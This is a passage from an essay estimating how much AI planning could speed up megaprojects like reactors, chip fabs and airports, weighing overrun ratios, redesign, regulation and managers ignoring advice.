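The faster builders often had more experienced crews and different regulators as well as better plans, so better planning alone probably explains only part of these ratios. But AI might eventually plan better than any of these builders, so the ratios are not a strict upper limit on what it could gain. Judging by these ratios, a gain of 1.4 to 2 times seems realistic for a badly run project, and anyone who expects much more needs a reason besides the removal of ordinary mistakes.

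Late projects did not always have ample talent, as Flamanville and Vogtle showed, so their overruns can't prove that more thinking would have been useless. But some of the missing talent was available. EDF could have appointed a full-time project leader at Flamanville long before 2015. A company that does not use the expertise it already has may not use AI well either, even if AI is much cheaper.

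Famous failures are also a biased sample. The typical public-sector IT project finished 24 percent late, so removing its entire overrun would make it only 1.24 times as fast. According to National Academies slides on reactor construction, builders can deliver megaprojects on time and on budget. In a sample of mostly ordinary projects, planning would look less important because there would be less delay to remove. Projects that finish on time can still be slow, though, as TSMC's first Arizona factory was.

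AI might avoid a bottleneck by changing the product. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?*, an essay by an engineer who builds AI systems, argues that research, design and coordination may limit the supply of advanced equipment more than physical production does. It gives the example of an MRI scanner, which is expensive largely because its magnet requires complex machines that manufacturers produce in small numbers. Much of the cost of those machines is skilled labour, so if AI made that labour nearly free, the scanner could become much cheaper without any new source of metal.

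This is the best argument for expecting gains well above the ceiling. The National Academies slides likewise recommend treating reactors as products rather than projects, and solar farms show how much faster construction can be with small, identical parts. But a redesigned reactor needs new tests, new suppliers and a new licence. The first few might well take longer than another AP1000, so redesign is more promising over ten or twenty years than over three.

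Hyperdimensional's short story *The Building Company* imagines a complete redesign of construction. AI simulates each building 10,000 times, then directs robots whose jobs no longer match those of plumbers or electricians. Even in this optimistic story, many cities ban the company or slow it down with procedures.

Urgency could change such rules, as the NRC's faster review of TerraPower's plant suggests. A country that feared losing an industrial race might change them much more. But urgency also contributed to EDF's early start and to the plan to open Berlin's terminal before its fire controls were ready. Governments would gain most by speeding up approvals while still requiring a finished design. AI would make this easier, because the drawings would take months instead of years.

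Managers may also ignore good advice, as they did at Vogtle, on the Big Dig and in the launch of Phoenix. This limits the benefits in the first table, which all assume that managers follow the plan. Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold gain likewise requires workers and firms to do what AI tells them. A commenter on the engineer's essay adds that people will probably want to keep deciding what to build and whether the result is good enough, and that these decisions could take longer than most forecasters expect.

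A lender could make advice harder to ignore by refusing to release funds until its own AI had checked the drawings and the schedule. With cheap AI, lenders and regulators could check far more of a project than a few monitors could at Vogtle, but they would still have to be willing to stop it.
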